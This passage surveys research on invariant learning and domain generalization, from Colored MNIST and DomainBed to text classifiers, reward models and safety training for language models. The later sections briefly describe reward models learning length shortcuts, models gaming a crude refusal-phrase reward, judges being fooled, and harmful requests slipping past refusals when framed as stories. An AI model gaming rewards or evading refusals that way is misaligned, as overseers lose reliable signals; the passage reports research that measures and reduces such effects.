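Adding one training environment can also change what a benchmark tests. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added one to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst environment remained far from the median when colour predicted the label correctly 70% of the time in the added environment, but was much closer to it when colour did so only 20% of the time.

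The difference comes from the pooled data. When the reversed environment is hidden, colour predicts the label correctly in 80% of the pooled training images in the first version and 63% in the second, assuming environments of equal size. Shape is already the better predictor in the second version, so relying on colour gains little under ERM.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one spurious-correlation benchmark could do poorly on another, and that some of these benchmarks did not meaningfully measure a method's performance. They advise practitioners to choose a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem, which requires some idea of which correlation is likely to stop holding.

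ERM's success on DomainBed is therefore weak evidence of how it performs when a strong correlation reverses. The results are still relevant when the expected change is to new cameras or new styles of picture, and in those cases they favour a good backbone and careful training.

### Phone sensors and multimodal data

Two large studies from 2026 extend the comparison beyond photographs. Neither includes IRM, but both test other methods designed for new environments.

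Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, trained models to recognize activities such as walking or climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors. They ran 410,400 experiments with four network architectures and 13 training objectives. The hidden environment was a different dataset in one set of tests and a different phone position on the body in the other. No objective beat ERM overall by a statistically significant margin in either set. ERM++, a stronger recipe for ordinary training that includes weight averaging, came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points on new datasets.

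V-REx, the method that equalizes risks across environments, was especially sensitive to its settings. On new datasets, only 21% of its runs beat plain ERM, and its average over all settings was 7.0 points lower. This may be because some datasets are harder than others, in which case equal risks are the wrong goal.

Combinations of methods did better. ERM++ with a network that adapts its filters to each input gained 2.9 points on new datasets. Adding self-supervised pretraining to that combination gave a gain of 4.9 points on new body positions. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Napoli and Borin ranked the combinations by test accuracy. Choosing the saved model with familiar validation data gave such combinations only 53% of the possible gain on new datasets and 26% on new positions.

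Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared ERM with eight specialized methods for combining several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and concluded that the specialized methods offered only marginal improvements. The gap between ERM and the best method varied widely between tasks:

| Task | ERM | Best specialized method | Trained on the test environment |
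|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, from video, sound and motion | 63.0% | 68.1% | 74.5% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures | 67.9% | 71.4% | 91.7% |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

The gain of 8.3 points on the motor faults seems too large to call "marginal". The best method differs between tasks, and nobody could have known beforehand which one to pick. But MOOSA had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten comparisons with several training environments, counting each combination of inputs separately. Unlike IRM, MOOSA gives the network extra training tasks, such as reconstructing one kind of input from another. Dong and colleagues also tested JAT, which aims to learn features that can't be used to identify the environment they came from. It beat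 ERM by only 1.0 point on the motor faults.

### When invariance discards too much

ERM shows a different weakness on medical images. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026), in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, compared methods for outlining organs and other structures in three-dimensional scans. They scored each outline by its overlap with the correct one, with 100 being a perfect match. One form of augmentation, which passes scans through random filters and mixes the results, beat ERM on all six datasets. It raised the score from 25.3 to 50.3 when the test scans came from a different phase of imaging, but only from 83.0 to 84.1 when they came from different prostate imaging sites.

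This kind of augmentation does not need environment labels, which Diaz and colleagues note are rare in medical datasets. It works when a person can guess which aspects of the images will change and imitate those changes during training.

Diaz and colleagues also tested features from a pretrained model that vary little between scanner types. Training on these features alone was no better than training on the original scans with heavy augmentation. They argue that relying on invariant features alone limits accuracy, because within any one environment the unstable features carry additional information about the label.

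That information may be impossible to use in a new environment. In the reversed environment of Colored MNIST, someone who knew about the reversal could predict the opposite of the label associated with each colour in training and be right 90% of the time. A model trained beforehand cannot do this, because its training data don't show the reversal. Diaz and colleagues' method gives the network both stable and unstable inputs and hides random parts of them during training, so that it cannot depend on the unstable ones alone.

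Requiring invariance across many environments can also reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues studied features whose distribution for each label is the same in every environment. Each new environment adds a constraint, so the best features that meet all of them can become less informative about the label but not more. They tested this on digits that varied in both rotation and colour, keeping the total number of training images fixed. As they added environments, CORAL's accuracy first rose and then fell from its peak, by 2.6 points with a weak penalty and 7.9 points with a strong one.

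MESSI avoids some of this loss by matching features only within subsets of the environments, which it learns during training. On PACS, the same network scored 89.1% without any matching, 87.1% with matching across all environments, and 90.9% with the full MESSI method. MESSI scored 4.7 points higher than ordinary DeiT-S/16 on PACS, but 2.9 of those points came from the change of architecture. It took 12 times as long to train as ERM with ResNet-50.

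### Where invariance methods win

The clearest gains over ERM are still on Colored MNIST, when test images are used to choose the model. IRM scored 11.7 points higher than ERM in the DomainBed experiment. In Do and colleagues' comparison, ERM scored 57.8%, V-REx 67.0%, and Fishr, which matches the variance of the gradients across environments, 68.8%. But V-REx scored 11.2 points lower than ERM on DomainNet, a large collection of pictures.

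Fishr's results are more encouraging because it doesn't seem to lose accuracy relative to ERM. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 figures for ResNet-50, it averaged 60.8%, one point above ERM, and scored higher on each of the four datasets. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* reports state-of-the-art accuracy on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home for a method designed to learn which of three kinds of invariance suits the data.

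More data can shrink IRM's advantage even on coloured digits. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* reports a test on a version of Colored MNIST where ERM was less misled by colour. With 500 training examples, IRM scored 72% and ERM 69%; with 2,000, they scored 91% and 90%. These differences are about the size of the variation between runs. The paper suggests that IRM-like methods do best when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between environments, and that the changes in DomainBed's photographs are often too subtle and complex.

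Results on clinical data were similar. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test environment. The specialized methods beat ERM significantly only when the correlation was so strong that ERM relied on it completely and did worse than chance. Even then, they remained far less accurate than a model trained on data without the added correlation.

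## Prompts and contexts as environments for language models

A large language model learns from text pooled from many sources, mostly without a record of who wrote it or under what conditions. Where the source of a text is recorded, researchers can treat each source as an environment, since a book review and a tweet may express the same opinion in different vocabulary. With a model that follows instructions, they can also create environments by changing the prompt. They can ask one question in several wordings or languages, ask the model to answer as a lawyer or a doctor, or have it rewrite a problem in a new setting. Such variations are often called contexts.

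IRM may need more environments than there are spurious features to discard, and recorded environments are scarce. Contexts are easy to write, and their writer can decide what should stay the same, for instance by changing only the wording. But Lopez-Paz warns that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources, because they can all share the errors of its training corpus. If a false claim has a 30% chance of appearing in any one source, five independent sources would all repeat it only 0.24% of the time. Five personas of a model that has learned the claim, however, may all repeat it, so their agreement is hardly evidence that it is true.

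### Planted shortcuts in text classifiers

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues note that existing divisions of text have not helped IRM much. In 2021, for example, Dranker and others treated the genres in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, as environments and found little benefit. IRM did better when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

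Grunenwald and colleagues also build their environments. DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, turns each text into 768 numbers, and a single linear layer predicts the label from them. DistilBERT stays fixed, so ERM and IRMv1 train the same layer and differ only in their objective. The tasks are to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, what topic a news article covers, and whether a plot description belongs to a thriller or a romance.

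The researchers created shortcuts in three ways:

- **A word that follows the label.** They inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words throughout the text. It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- **A hidden common cause.** A hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misreported this variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
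- **Selection.** They chose texts so that an existing property matched the label in 70% of one environment and 90% of the other. The property was the star rating for reviews and the length for articles and plots, so that most romances were long and most thrillers short.

They then reversed each shortcut in the test environment. The table gives test accuracy for ERM, followed by IRM:

| Shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Thriller or romance |
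|---|---|---|---|
| Word that follows the label | 11.7%, 67.2% | 41.7%, 79.8% | 14.7%, 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1%, 63.8% | 24.4%, 69.9% | 62.2%, 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4%, 72.1% | 75.6%, 83.6% | 20.9%, 70.1% |

IRM won all nine comparisons but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on familiar data. However, Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight, λ = 100, by accuracy under the reversed shortcut, which a practitioner could not do. The results for a hidden common cause are also doubtful. In the search for a penalty weight, which averaged over different strengths of the shortcut, ERM scored higher than IRM in every setting with a hidden common cause, although they write that IRM always won.

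Label noise matters here as it did on Colored MNIST. In the experiments with a word correlated with the label, the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels. When they flipped none, ERM scored 80.7% on news topics in the same search, and IRM scored 73.3% at λ = 100.

IRM only partly removed two more realistic shortcuts. One was gender in short biographies, where the task was to tell two professions apart. The person's gender was typical of the profession in 99% of the biographies in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test data. Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy rose from 43.4% with ERM to 78.8% with IRM. For attorneys and paralegals, whose biographies were the most alike, it rose from 8.4% to only 47.1%, about the same as guessing.

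The other shortcut was an actor's name in film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name went mostly into positive reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones:

| Method | Original review | Name agrees with label | Name contradicts label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 75.9% | 87.0% | 57.4% |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 71.6% | 72.6% | 67.1% |

IRM depended on the names more than the averages suggest. Putting Freeman's name into negative reviews lowered IRM's accuracy on them by 14.8 points, compared with 22.1 points for ERM. Putting Sandler's name into positive reviews raised IRM's accuracy by 5.1 points, so the strong penalty had reversed the effect of that name instead of removing it. A weaker penalty, λ = 10, gave slightly better overall accuracy than ERM but left most of the reliance on names.

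Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT learned unequal associations for the two actors during pretraining. The IRMv1 penalty may also contribute, because errors on positive and negative reviews can cancel out in it.

### Reward models and answer length

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. If people preferred the longer answer in most training comparisons, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and the chat model may then learn to pad its answers.

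*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) states the desired invariance as

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′))

for all z and z′, where r is the reward and T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if the answer had length z. The same condition works for other spurious features, but someone has to name the feature first.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses actual environments, one with human preferences and one without. In a test of its domain adaptation method, DIAL, the task was to pick the odd one out of five foods. When the labelled examples each contained four fruits and one other food, the rule "pick whatever is not a fruit" was always right. A reward model trained only on these examples often did no better than chance on other categories of food. DIAL also used unlabelled examples from the new category and learned the intended rule.

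*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an invariance penalty without environments. The method splits a language model's features into two parts and computes the reward from only the first. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the unused part, and training changes the features to make it fail.

It is unclear why this would keep length out of the reward. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the penalty pushes it out of the unused part. Another term requires the two parts together to preserve the original features, so length could end up in the part that sets the reward. Limiting the information in that part may counteract this, but nothing in the training data marks length as a shortcut.

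The measured results are better than this argument suggests. On mathematics problems, the average reward hardly changed with the length of the answer. In another test, Yang and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training. Their model's accuracy on altered test dialogues fell by 1.7 points, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reward model. A different approach adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) refine this approach in *Selective Tie Learning*.

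### Safety training across different wordings

A chat model may refuse a harmful request made directly but comply when the same request comes inside a story. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, treat the two prompts as one intent in two contexts. They call a context an anchor if a program can check the answer, as with a multiple-choice question about the request. Other contexts, such as a role-play that hides the request, are open-ended, and a language model has to judge the answers. They built similar groups of prompts from moral choices and school mathematics problems.

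V-REx, which penalizes differences in risk between environments, would be an obvious way to make behaviour consistent. Here the risk is the negative of the average reward. With R_a for the anchor and R_o for the open-ended context, the objective is

½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)²

Training can reduce the penalty by improving the open-ended answers or by making the anchor answers worse. Suppose R_a is 0.1 and R_o is 0.6. A small increase δ in R_a adds δ/2 to the average risk but reduces the penalty by λδ/4, so the total falls whenever λ is above 2.

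Wang and colleagues replace the penalty by

λ(R_o − R_a)²

and treat R_a as a constant when they compute the gradient. The penalty can then act only through the open-ended answers. It pushes their reward up if it is below the anchor's, and down if it is above, on the theory that an unusually high reward means the model has found a way to fool the judge. They call this Anchor Invariance Regularization, or AIR. It assumes that the two rewards are on comparable scales, much as V-REx assumes that environments are equally difficult.

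The baselines are GRPO and GSPO, two reinforcement learning methods that compare several answers to the same prompt, each with and without V-REx. Each method trained Qwen-2.5-14B on the same groups of prompts. The main measure is group accuracy, the share of intents for which the model gets every variant right. It is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. GPT-5.2 handled 85.1% of the new safety prompts correctly but got every variant right for only 26.5% of the intents.

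On test prompts produced by different models and procedures from the training prompts, group accuracy was:

| Training | Safety | Moral choices | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.7% | 14.7% | 40.7% | 23.1% |
| GRPO with V-REx | 8.8% | 3.7% | 42.5% | 18.3% |
| GRPO with AIR | 60.8% | 47.8% | 61.1% | 56.5% |

The gain over GRPO is 33.5 percentage points, compared with 12.7 on prompts like those in training. With GSPO, AIR raised the average on new prompts from 30.2% to 54.8%, although the mathematics score fell from 54.9% to 51.3%. V-REx hurt performance most on safety and moral choices, where the judge is least reliable. This fits the analysis of the penalty.

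Wang and colleagues also replaced the judge with a crude rule that rewarded any open-ended answer containing a phrase such as "I am sorry". The models trained with GRPO and AIR both learned to satisfy the rule, but only the AIR model had become safer according to a stricter judge. The anchors supplied the reliable information that the rule lacked. The safety prompts all come from harmful requests, so these scores alone don't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests with similar wording.

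### Rewriting reasoning problems

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the worked solutions of a larger one. A student that learns a calculation from questions about money may fail when the same calculation concerns a dose of medicine. Cheng et al. had GPT-4.5 extract the logical structure of each problem and rewrite the problem in four fields: mathematics, medicine, law and science. Their method, invariant gradient alignment, computes a separate gradient for each version and multiplies the average gradient of each parameter by

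exp(−τV)

where V is the variance of the parameter's gradient across the four versions and τ is 0.5. If the four gradients are all 1, the update stays at 1. If they are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the average is also 1 but V is 4, so the update shrinks to about 0.14.

The student's accuracy on unfamiliar problems from ARB, a test of advanced reasoning, was 65.1% with ERM, 69.1% with IRM, 69.8% with V-REx and 79.4% with the new method. Most of the gain came from the rewritten problems. Training on all four versions while simply averaging the gradients gave 75.1%, so damping conflicting gradients added 4.3 points.

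Generated contexts can also inflate test accuracy. In the experiment, accuracy rose to 89.2% when the training data included other versions of the test problems, because the student partly recognized the problems' structure. All versions of a problem therefore have to stay on the same side of the split between training and test data.

### Stable answers and probable answers

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz proposes using contexts after training, to decide which answers to trust. Language models learn to produce probable text, but a statement's probability does not determine whether it is true. If a training corpus repeated "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, a model would satisfy its training objective by answering "Berlin". People dismiss such a claim when encyclopedias, teachers and newspapers contradict it, even if it dominates their largest source. Lopez-Paz borrows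 the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that a fact is objective if it stays the same under all "admissible transformations", such as a change of observer or measuring instrument.

The proposed test for a language model is to change the context of a question. The model first lists perspectives that might affect the answer, then answers from each one, and finally extracts what the answers have in common. For a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. Self-consistency, an existing technique, samples many answers to one unchanged prompt and takes a majority vote, so it cannot detect when the prompt itself caused the answer. If the answers have nothing in common, Lopez-Paz would have the model decline to answer.

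Lopez-Paz thinks written answers could succeed where IRM struggled with labels alone. The label "waterbird" doesn't show whether a classifier used the background, but a model's written reasoning might mention the water. This helps only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. The paper only sketches the procedure and reports no experiments with it.

The main difficulty is deciding which contexts are admissible. A diagnosis should not depend on which specialist gives it, but it may well depend on the patient's age. Treating age as a mere change of context would discard correct answers along with spurious ones. Lopez-Paz accepts that nobody can list the admissible contexts in advance and expects people, or the model itself, to revise the list as they learn which facts are stable. Adding contexts indiscriminately doesn't solve the problem, because the answers may end up with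 nothing in common. Lopez-Paz recommends using contexts from outside the model, such as other models, retrieved documents or experiments, to catch errors that run through a whole corpus.

Some questions, such as those about what people ought to do, have no single answer. For these, Lopez-Paz points to a method that simulates different people and preserves their disagreement. Dates are a poor choice of context for a model that keeps learning after deployment, since a new fact would look unstable merely because it was not true before.
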